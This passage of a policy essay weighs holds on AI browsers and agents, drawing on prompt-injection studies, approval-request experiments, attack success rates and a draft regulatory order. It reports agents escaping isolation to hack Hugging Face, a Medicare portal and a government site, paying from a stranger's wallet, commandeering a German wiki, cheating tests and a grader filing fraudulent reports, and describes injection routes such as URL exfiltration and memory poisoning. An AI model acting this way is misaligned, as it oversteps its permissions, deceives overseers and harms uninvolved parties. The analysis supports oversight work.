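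The case for withholding is much stronger for the part of the product that causes most of the damage. Suppose that acting inside email and bank accounts causes $1,800 of the $2,000 loss in the invented example but provides only $1 of the $5 benefit. The break-even h for withholding just that function is then about 0.07%, less than a quarter of the figure for the whole browser. These shares are guesses, but a browser that can compare hotels without opening anyone's inbox would probably still be useful with most of the danger removed.

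An assistant that only summarises public pages has the same flaw, but an attacker can do little more with it than mislead the user into, for example, believing a false claim or calling a scammer's phone number. With an average loss of $50, a benefit of $2 a month and the same 25% switching, the break-even h is about 5.3%, so withholding the category would be justified only if more than one user in 20 fell victim every month. Clear labels and links to the original page would be a more sensible response.

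This applies only to assistants with such limited abilities, not to one that can also read and send email, whatever the company calls it.

### Marcus's call for a recall

Gary Marcus argued for holding back a much broader category in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (10 October 2026), a response to a New York Times report about an incident with Anthropic's agents. He had long thought that OpenAI was handling such incidents badly, and he took similar trouble at a second company as proof that current agents "simply cannot be trusted". He wrote that they should come off the market until companies can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes".

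Marcus wanted the Trump administration to impose a "temporary recall" and dismissed its request for more disclosure as far too weak. He also quoted David Robinson, a former AI company employee, who thought the industry's internal controls fell far short of those at a nuclear power plant. His post does not define "open-ended" or give a test that a repaired agent would have to pass.

Marcus had asked for less six weeks earlier, in a PBS interview on 31 August (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*). He called for industry standards that change over time and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. He blamed OpenAI for weak monitoring and for failing to isolate its agents properly.

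The best-documented incident is the attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test.

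About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to an outside investigation that Perez cites. Most already had the answers the test required but wrongly believed they needed more, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of its teams had seen signs of the agents' message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was.

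OpenAI began publishing other cases in September. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described the first reports under the company's new disclosure system. By 16 October there were 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini describes these among the later ones:

- An internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI rated this case critical.
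- A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June. OpenAI found out in September.
- On 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

Two more incidents affected organisations that were not involved in OpenAI's tests. A group of its agents took over a German wiki to use as a message board, and the company said nothing for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). In Australia, an agent broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

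As far as anyone knows, the Medicare breach was more embarrassing than damaging. The website held aggregate figures on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "at this stage" the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

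Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. The date of the breach is unclear. Coker puts it in June, but AsiaOne quotes Albanese as saying 18 July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

### Do AI agents have defective brakes?

Marcus's comparison to a car with bad brakes works well in one respect, because both products can harm people who never chose to use them. The German wiki's owners had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents, and neither had the Australian government, at least for that task. This harm to outsiders is the best part of his case, because OpenAI's customers could not have prevented it by being more careful.

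The comparison with car brakes is less convincing about what went wrong. A mechanic can find a worn brake, replace it and check that the car now stops, but OpenAI has no single part to replace. It blames the Hugging Face attack on four behaviours: its models cheated on tests, refused to give up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. These are also behaviour faults rather than security flaws, since no outsider tricked the agents into misbehaving.

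However, not knowing how to fix a product is no reason to leave it on sale. The grounding of the 737 MAX is a better comparison than brakes, because that fault lay in how flight software, a sensor, pilots and the certification process worked together. Perez recounts that airlines could fly the planes again only after a software change, new training and a fresh review. But the FAA was dealing with one model of aircraft and two fatal crashes. Marcus's category includes agents that do very different work and come from many companies, and none of the incidents above is known to have injured anyone.

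A bigger problem is that the market recall Marcus wants would have missed much of the danger, because it would cover only released products. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and the company says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

That reply has limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did offer to the public, also took part in the attack and copied some private test data to a public page. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents and classifies most of them as having happened in real use. Of those, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. The count therefore depends heavily on which companies publish their failures, and a recall based on it would give those companies a reason to stop publishing them.

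The case for withholding open-ended agents is weaker than the case for withholding AI browsers on one of the six conditions, which is whether lesser measures would be enough. Marcus himself said in August that OpenAI had neglected basic precautions. If he is right, nobody yet knows whether good isolation and monitoring would be enough. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. The grader incident on 6 October suggests that such measures need outside checking, but not that they have failed altogether.

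The lost benefit would also be much larger, because the category could include agents that write software, do research and defend networks. According to a company statement quoted by Perez, Hugging Face's "security team and agents" stopped the July attack. If those were AI agents with internet access, a recall that covered them would have deprived the victim of their help while OpenAI's tests continued.

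The chance of a catastrophe is the main thing that could outweigh this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents on the market create a 1% chance each month of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a month, or $10 for each of 100 million users. A hold that prevented three-quarters of that loss would save $7.50 per user, which is more than a $5 benefit. Marcus may believe something like this. But nobody can measure the 1%, and if the true figure were 0.1%, the same hold would cost more than it saved.

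The incidents justify strong action, but not yet the recall that Marcus proposes. A better hold would keep models under test off the internet until someone outside the company has checked that they are isolated. That would have addressed the Hugging Face attack directly while letting customers keep the products they were using.

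## How narrow should a hold be, and what should end it?

A hold on AI browsers works best if it covers a combination of abilities rather than a named product or model. The best reason to end it is a design that prevents serious harm even after an attacker has fooled the agent. A low attack success rate is a weaker reason, because attackers can keep trying. A promise to ask the user before acting is also weaker, because people often approve harmful requests.

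### Name, model or function

If a regulator had withheld "ChatGPT Atlas" by name in June 2026, the order would have covered nothing after 9 August, although much the same agent was still available in the ChatGPT app. Bonifacic (2026) argued in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* that OpenAI had not given up on browsers. A company could make the same move deliberately to escape a hold.

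Withholding the underlying model would not have protected Comet's users, because Comet leaked data about as often with a Claude model as with a Gemini model. Withholding either one would also have stopped products that never open a web page. The risk also depends heavily on the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against the model alone and in none when it ran with the company's strongest safeguards.

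A definition by function avoids most of this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, names three properties of an agent:

- It can process input from untrustworthy sources.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. A travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's details would have to ask before booking or paying. A research assistant could browse the web freely, but only in a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent could work on a company's internal systems if it read only material from trusted authors.

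| Definition | What it covers | What it misses | What it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT Atlas" | Atlas | The ChatGPT app with much the same agent; Comet | Atlas with its agent turned off |
| Products running one named model | Comet, when it uses that model | Comet, when it uses another | Products that never open a web page |
| Browsers with an AI agent | Comet, Chrome, Edge | Claude's extension for Chrome; the ChatGPT app | Agents that work only while logged out |
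| Agents with all three properties | All of these products, when their agents act in the user's accounts | Agents with two properties that mislead their users | Some agents that are already well protected |

The BragJack attack that Ofonagoro described affected four browsers and one extension, which is a good reason to leave the word "browser" out of the test.

Makers could try to get around a functional definition too. A company could split its product into two agents that pass messages to each other, one that reads web pages and another that holds the user's passwords. It could put the third property in an optional add-on. It could also call an assistant "read-only" even though it can open any web address. An attacker could then have the assistant send out a stolen login code by including it in the address it opens. To prevent this, Meta would stop its travel assistant from visiting addresses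 that the agent has made up.

Memory is a subtler way around Meta's rule, which counts properties within a session. An agent with memory can read a hostile page in one session and open the user's inbox in the next. *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, summarizes research showing that instructions planted in memory files can hijack later sessions. A hold should therefore treat components that share text or memory as one product, whatever the maker calls them.

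A maker can also take its product out of the category by actually removing one of the three properties, and regulators should welcome that. German makers of children's watches could likewise remove the listening function when it became illegal.

### Lesser measures, from warnings to withdrawal

The measures below run roughly from the one that takes least away from users to the one that takes most.

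| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Use by people who read it and change their plans | Very little | Weak, since people often overlook warnings |
| Off by default | Exposure of people who never wanted the agent | A click for everyone else | Weak for people who do want it |
| Approval before each action | Harmful actions that the user recognises | Constant interruptions | Poor with ordinary prompts, better with detailed ones |
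| Blocked sites | Direct access to listed sites | No help on those sites | Good for listed sites, but an open inbox can undermine it |
| Logged-out use | Misuse of the user's accounts | No help with email or existing accounts | Good, because the agent has no access to misuse |
| No new users | Growth in the number of people exposed | Newcomers lose the product | None for existing users |
| Limited testers | Exposure of the general public | Nearly everyone loses the product | Good, as with Microsoft's Recall |
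| Full withdrawal | All further harm from the product | Everyone loses it | Good, unless people move to something as risky |

A more restrictive hold doesn't always protect users more. South Korea's stop on new DeepSeek downloads, for example, didn't protect existing users. Limiting a product to logged-out use lets everyone keep using it and removes most of what an attacker wants.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out use of Atlas for any task that didn't need the user's accounts. Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, called this mode "very smart" in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, and already ran coding agents in a similar way. A hijacked agent in this mode can't read the user's inbox, but it can still mislead the user or pass on anything the user typed into the request.

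Willison was less impressed by Atlas's "watch mode", which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user looked away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent carried on both times. This was one person's quick try just after launch, but it is a reason to test a protective measure in the released product before accepting it as a substitute for a hold.

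Turning the agent off by default protects people who would never have chosen it, but it does little for enthusiasts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with the coding agent began with permission checks switched off altogether, and that 62% of users had either bypassed the checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Programmers are probably more confident about relaxing these checks than most people, but they should also understand the risk better.

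### Do people read approval requests?

Three studies from 2026 tested whether people refuse harmful requests from an agent, and the results vary a lot.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was explaining why it had made the automated check the default.

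*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. In another group, an automated reviewer referred all seven to the participants, who still approved nearly half.

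A third group set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants in all three groups felt well in control.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that seem harmless unless one knows what happened earlier. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

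The 80 volunteers each saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

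Better requests clearly help, but the study was exploratory and too small to show that the one-sentence consequence works better than the full log. Even with the best version, about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through.

Anthropic's testers probably did worst because they saw one dangerous request among dozens of routine ones. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, which would keep people alert. Real attacks are presumably rare, so everyday use is probably closer to Anthropic's conditions.

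Repeated requests also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent go ahead without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that when a user refuses a request, agents often look for another way to do the same thing.

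Approval before every action is a poor substitute for a hold, but a few well-explained approvals might be a useful part of one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans give people more to disagree about, which may explain some of the gap. But people also seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, so asking once before the agent opens the inbox is probably more useful than asking thirty times afterwards.

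### Four exit conditions

The easiest condition to check for ending a hold is a patch for one known attack. This suits ordinary programming mistakes, and requiring a certain version number worked reasonably well for the temporary blocks on Java. But a patch is little evidence of safety when the problem is prompt injection, or when the fix is a jailbreak filter like the one that preceded Fable 5's return, because an attacker can reword the text.

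A maximum attack success rate has serious problems, explained in the next part, though it looks more rigorous because it covers many attacks and gives every maker the same target.

A third possibility is to require a design that prevents the harm even if the model is fooled. Pupneja's *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* attributes the weakness of browser agents to a failure to separate the content an agent reads from control over what it may do. A design that separates the two would let a web page inform the agent but not authorise its actions. SOPGuard and INTACT are attempts at such a design.

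A tester can check such a design by giving the agent the attacker's instructions directly, rather than trying to trick it into following them, and seeing what it can do. The result depends much less on clever wording. It should also still hold if the model changes, as long as the protection is in the browser and not in the model, which removes much of the retesting problem.

Designs can fail as well. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where each file came from and blocks forbidden transfers. With one agent, it cut harmful effects from 43.3% of runs to 5.0% but did not eliminate them.

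Independent approval keeps the maker from grading its own work, but it isn't really a separate test, because the approver still has to decide what to check. An outside tester can also keep some attacks secret from the maker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Claude Code's automated check. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, waited for the company to improve the check, and then tried others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, so Anthropic had fixed more than the examples it was given.

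The approver also has to test the product that people use. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to attack several models with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts against Claude Opus 5 with its automated check on succeeded, compared with 5.8% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. But Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser instead of the companies' Chrome extensions, so it tested slightly different products from the ones people use.

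### Why a low success rate can mislead

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

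| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attempt costs an attacker almost nothing, so a regulator that sets a threshold per attempt has to say how many attempts it expects.

Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in a browser on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 40 scenarios. Instead, the successes were all in 11 scenarios, where more than four attempts in ten worked. The 3.7% average therefore describes almost none of the scenarios. The model was nearly safe in most of them but easy to hijack in a few, and an attacker only has to find one of those few.

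The choice of measure can also change how far apart two products look to a regulator. In the same test, attackers succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, a quarter of the rate for Opus 5, but they broke nearly as many scenarios, nine compared with 11.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts worked when the model operated a computer through its screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Since the danger to an AI browser comes from web pages, a good score in chat shouldn't count towards ending a hold.

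### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses a set list of attacks, so makers can train against those attacks, or similar ones, and improve their scores even if a new attack would still work. Attackers see which attacks fail and change them. Automated rewriting did this very effectively in the SOPBench study.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest how large the gap can be. On a fixed set of 1,130 attacks taken from a hacking competition, an attacker's chance of success on one attempt was 0.5%. In the browser test, where attackers refined their text against the system, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. Neither figure includes extra safeguards. The tasks were different, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, but a regulator who had seen only the 0.5% would have badly underestimated the risk in a browser.

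Adaptive tests can in turn exaggerate the danger. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests could practise on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk being caught with each attempt. An adaptive test therefore gives a reasonable upper estimate of the danger from attackers of similar skill, rather than a prediction.

With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 had no failures in the 129 scenarios, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered it nearly immune in its own software. This progress should count in the product's favour. But the result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers will try. The test also covered only one company's product.

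On this evidence, the best condition for ending a hold is a design test by an outside assessor. A period of adaptive attack can then show whether the design has flaws nobody anticipated.

### A model order for AI browsers

The draft below withholds only the agent's access to sensitive accounts, which seems to cause most of the danger. Its numbers are judgements, and a regulator could reasonably choose others.

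1. **Scope.** This order covers any software, whatever its name or form, in which an AI agent can open web pages that the maker does not control, use the user's logged-in accounts, and send data out or change anything. Components that exchange text or share memory count as one product. A test version offered to the public counts as a product.
2. **What makers must do.** Within 14 days, makers must stop these agents from opening email, bank, health and government accounts, for new and existing users alike. All other functions may continue, including summaries and logged-out browsing.
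3. **Exceptions.** People who depend on an agent because of a disability may keep the function, with spending limits and a clear request before each payment or message. Volunteers may test it on accounts created for the purpose.
4. **Evidence.** The authority must publish a summary of attacks that worked on current versions from at least three makers, during ordinary use. It must explain why the protections already in place are not enough and describe at least one practical design that could pass the exit test. Makers receive the full details at once, and the public receives them after 90 days.
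5. **Exit test.** An assessor whom the maker did not choose gives the agent an attacker's instructions outright. The product passes if the agent still cannot take data out of a protected account, or change anything in it, beyond what the user asked for. Skilled attackers then have two weeks to find a way around the protections. If they find one, the maker must repair it and repeat the test.
6. **Approval requests.** If the protection depends on the user's approval, at least 90% of a sample of ordinary users must refuse the harmful requests, after answering at least 50 routine ones.
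7. **Release.** A product that passes leaves the order within seven days, whether or not its competitors have passed. The maker must repeat the test after any change that weakens or replaces the protections.
8. **Review date.** After 90 days, the authority must publish the results so far and decide whether a narrower order would be enough.
9. **Appeal.** A maker may appeal at any time on the grounds that its product is outside the scope or does not share the flaw. A reviewer from outside the authority must decide within 30 days.
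10. **Expiry.** The order ends automatically after 180 days. The authority may renew it once, for another 180 days, on the basis of new evidence.

The scope leaves out email assistants that never open a web page. They have much the same weakness, but most tests so far have covered agents that browse. The ruling on the 2010 drilling moratorium suggests that a regulator should gather evidence about email assistants before including them.

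Clause 6 is meant to be hard to meet. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 76% of the unsafe requests with the best design, and Anthropic's testers refused about 5% after 50 requests, so no approval request tested so far would pass. Makers would have to build protections that don't depend on the user's vigilance.

The order would require makers to pay for assessments, which would be hardest on small companies. Two weeks of attacks by skilled testers is expensive, and there may not be enough good testers to examine every product quickly. A regulator could shorten the wait by letting makers whose products share a browser engine and a set of protections take the design test together.

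### If nobody can fix the flaw

Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. He is right about attackers, but requiring AI browsers to stop every attack before a hold is lifted would probably turn the hold into a ban.

The model order avoids this by requiring something narrower than an AI that can't be fooled. A maker can already build a product that would probably pass, if it accepts fewer functions. Meta suggests letting an agent start on the open web, then making a one-way switch that removes its ability to communicate once it enters private systems. A browser could do the same with email. After opening the inbox, the agent could read messages but not send or delete them, and it couldn't visit another site or save anything to memory until the task was over. A hostile message could still distort the agent's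 summary, but it couldn't make the agent leak the user's login codes.

Requiring the authority to describe such a design at the start is the main protection against a hidden ban. If the authority can't describe one, the exit test is meaningless, and it should instead propose a permanent rule and defend it openly, with whatever consultation and legislation that requires. A permanent rule may well be justified for an agent that reads strangers' pages and controls a bank account without supervision.

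Automatic expiry carries the opposite risk, that makers could leave the flaw unfixed and wait a year for the order to lapse. Quick release for any product that passes gives them a reason to fix it, since the first company to pass would be the only one offering the full product. If every maker waits anyway, the authority still has a year to make the case for permanent rules.

An expiry date also helps keep a hold from relying on outdated evidence. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. An order based on the older model's results would have been wrong about the newer one, and without a review date, nobody would have been required to recheck it.

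## Who could credibly order or call for a hold?

The model order for AI browsers leaves open who would issue it. No American, EU or British authority clearly has the power to issue one today. The European Commission can restrict an AI model but has less power over a browser that uses one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a product that exposes people's bank accounts, but usually one company at a time. Developers could withhold their own agents immediately, but they have the most to lose by doing so.

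Anyone can call for a hold, but ordering one requires legal authority or control of the product. Either is more credible coming from a person or organization that understands the technology, can see the evidence, does not stand to gain from the decision, acts quickly and is accountable for its mistakes.

### Developers

A developer knows its product better than anyone and can, within hours, switch off an agent that depends on its servers. But it earns money from the agent, may lose customers to rivals if it acts alone, and would be judging its own work when it decided to end the hold. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) says that developers can also steer agents to favour the company over the user, a less visible conflict that no rule requires them to disclose.

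Developers also have to hear about flaws before they can act on them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outside security researchers. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no channel for reports, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%, though these can't be shares of all 264 companies because so few mentioned AI flaws.

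The gap between the two makes some sense, because prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, usually harms an innocent user. It is more worrying that makers of generative AI apps typically did not mention AI reports at all, while companies that build models usually clarified which ones they accept. A researcher who hijacks a start-up's AI browser may therefore not know whether the company will treat the hijack as a security flaw.

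Employees may know about a problem long before outsiders do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

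Mills's sources are anonymous, and they were worried about losing control of future models, a different problem from hidden text on a web page. Her report is therefore not evidence for a hold on AI browsers, but it is a good reason for any regulator to give employees a protected way to report what they know, since a company's public statements may not reflect the doubts of the people who test its products.

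### App stores and browser makers

Google can remove an extension from Chrome's store and disable copies that people have already installed, as it does with malicious extensions. Apple can remove an app from its store. Either company could impose a hold on other companies' agents faster than most governments could.

Google also sells a competing agent. If it disabled Claude for Chrome over prompt injection and left Gemini running, it would be removing a rival for a weakness its own product shares. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the largest platforms restrict other companies' software for security reasons only where strictly necessary and proportionate, so Google would need a test it was willing to apply to its own agent.

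Mozilla has less at stake, because the assistant that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested in Firefox could not act on pages. But Mozilla has long depended on a search deal with Google for most of its revenue. No store controls all distribution, since people can download Comet and the ChatGPT desktop app directly from their makers.

### Employers, banks and insurers

Employers can block AI browsers on work computers, as Gartner advised, without anyone's permission. They want to protect company data, but they also want the time that agents save. They have little reason to worry about an employee's personal accounts at home.

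Banks have gone further. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there. Customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. Citi's ban on outside agents is close to the main restriction in the model order.

Bank of America will keep its restriction while it works out who is liable when an AI agent authorises a payment. Because this condition concerns liability, not security, the bank could settle who pays for a theft and then admit an agent that was still easy to hijack.

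The banks have a plain conflict of interest. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Blocking agents to prevent theft therefore also helps banks keep cheap deposits. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) lists unauthorised transactions and security among the banks' concerns. Those concerns are reasonable, but a customer can't tell whether a bank blocked agents for security or to keep deposits.

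Other businesses have responded to agents so differently that commercial strategy must explain some of the variation. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart admits them through its own gateway, and United Airlines bans transactions by unauthorised bots, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026). The law professor Ellen Goodman argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that truly independent agents could help users resist the large platforms, so leaving holds to the platforms would give them a convenient way to block such agents.

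Insurers could discourage the use of AI browsers without blocking them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies. A company that bears its own losses may think harder about what its agents can access. Insurers' claims data could also eventually supply the missing figures on real thefts. But an insurer can protect itself with a broad exclusion whether or not a product is dangerous, and it has no stake in harm to people who hold no policy.

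### Outside researchers

Outside researchers have produced most of the public evidence against AI browsers and can publish within weeks, but they cannot order a hold. Some also gain from alarming results. Security companies sell protection, and academics benefit from attention. Amazon, whose report preceded the Fable 5 order, sells its own AI services.

The best way to address these conflicts is to let others repeat the work, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did. A call for a hold deserves more weight when a second team with different funding has reproduced the attack on the current version.

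### The Federal Trade Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission would struggle to act over an emptied bank account because it focuses on bodily injury. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates vehicles, so it could act if an agent built into a car endangered the driver, but not if an agent on a laptop leaked email.

The FTC's powers fit much better. Federal law lets it act against a business practice as unfair if the practice meets three conditions:

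- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Financial loss can count as injury, and "likely to cause" means that the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. The other two conditions closely match questions that a category hold already raises about whether people can protect themselves and how the harms balance. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the hotel company Wyndham that the FTC could use this power against poor data security.

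The FTC has also imposed something similar to a hold on one function. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC accused it of failing to prevent harm from false matches. However, the ban ends on a set date, whether or not the technology has passed a test.

In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order telling Perplexity to make Comet "reasonably secure" would invite the same objection. A ban on Comet opening email accounts until an assessor has run a specified test would be easier to defend.

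The FTC's main limit is scope, because it normally brings cases against one company at a time and a rule for the whole category could take years. It can still demand information from many companies at once, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven companies about AI companion chatbots, and it can ask a court for a temporary order while a case continues. Its independence is also less secure because President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

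### The order to disconnect Ivanti devices

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order a hold within the US government. In January 2024, attackers were exploiting two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets staff reach an office network from outside, and Ivanti Policy Secure, which controls access to a network. Ivanti had no patch yet, so on 19 January CISA told civilian federal agencies to apply the company's temporary workaround.

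Attackers found ways to bypass the workaround. On 31 January, CISA ordered the agencies to disconnect every copy of the two products by the end of 2 February. To reconnect one, an agency had to reset it to its factory settings, install a patched version, and replace the certificates, keys and passwords it held. Agencies also had to assume that attackers had compromised the accounts linked to the product.

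This is probably the clearest government example of "disconnect until fixed". CISA tried a lesser measure first and stopped using the products when that failed. Because a patch would not undo an earlier break-in, CISA also required new passwords before the hold could end. That March, it confirmed that attackers had broken into two of its own systems through Ivanti products.

CISA could order agencies to switch off AI browsers, as it did with Ivanti devices. It could not stop Perplexity from offering Comet to the public, because its binding directives cover only civilian federal agencies, not the armed forces or intelligence services. The Ivanti case was also easier because all the devices came from one company, criminals were already attacking them, and a patch was on its way.

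Companies that sell to the government would still have a reason to meet a CISA order's condition for lifting the hold, and private employers could copy the order without doing their own research. CISA's conflict of interest is milder than most, but it is part of the Department of Homeland Security and depends on software companies to share information about flaws.

### The Commerce Department and the White House

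The Commerce Department's powers are less suited to ordering holds than the Fable 5 order made them seem. Export controls concern foreign access, so a developer that could check its users' nationality might be able to keep selling a dangerous product throughout the United States.

The Commerce Department can also block technology linked to countries it considers foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it prohibited sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States because the company is Russian. A patch would not have changed that, so this was a ban rather than a hold. The same power would not cover an American company's browser.

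The department's testing centre, CAISI, has relevant technical skill. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it reported that new attacks had raised the success rate for hijacking an AI agent from 11% to 81%. It can test models but cannot order a hold. Its independence is also doubtful, because the department promotes American AI exports and part of the centre's job is to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome for American companies.

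Under the president's June 2026 executive order, vetting before release is formally voluntary, but the threat of export controls pressures developers to take part. A developer asked to wait has no published test to pass and no clear decision to appeal.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

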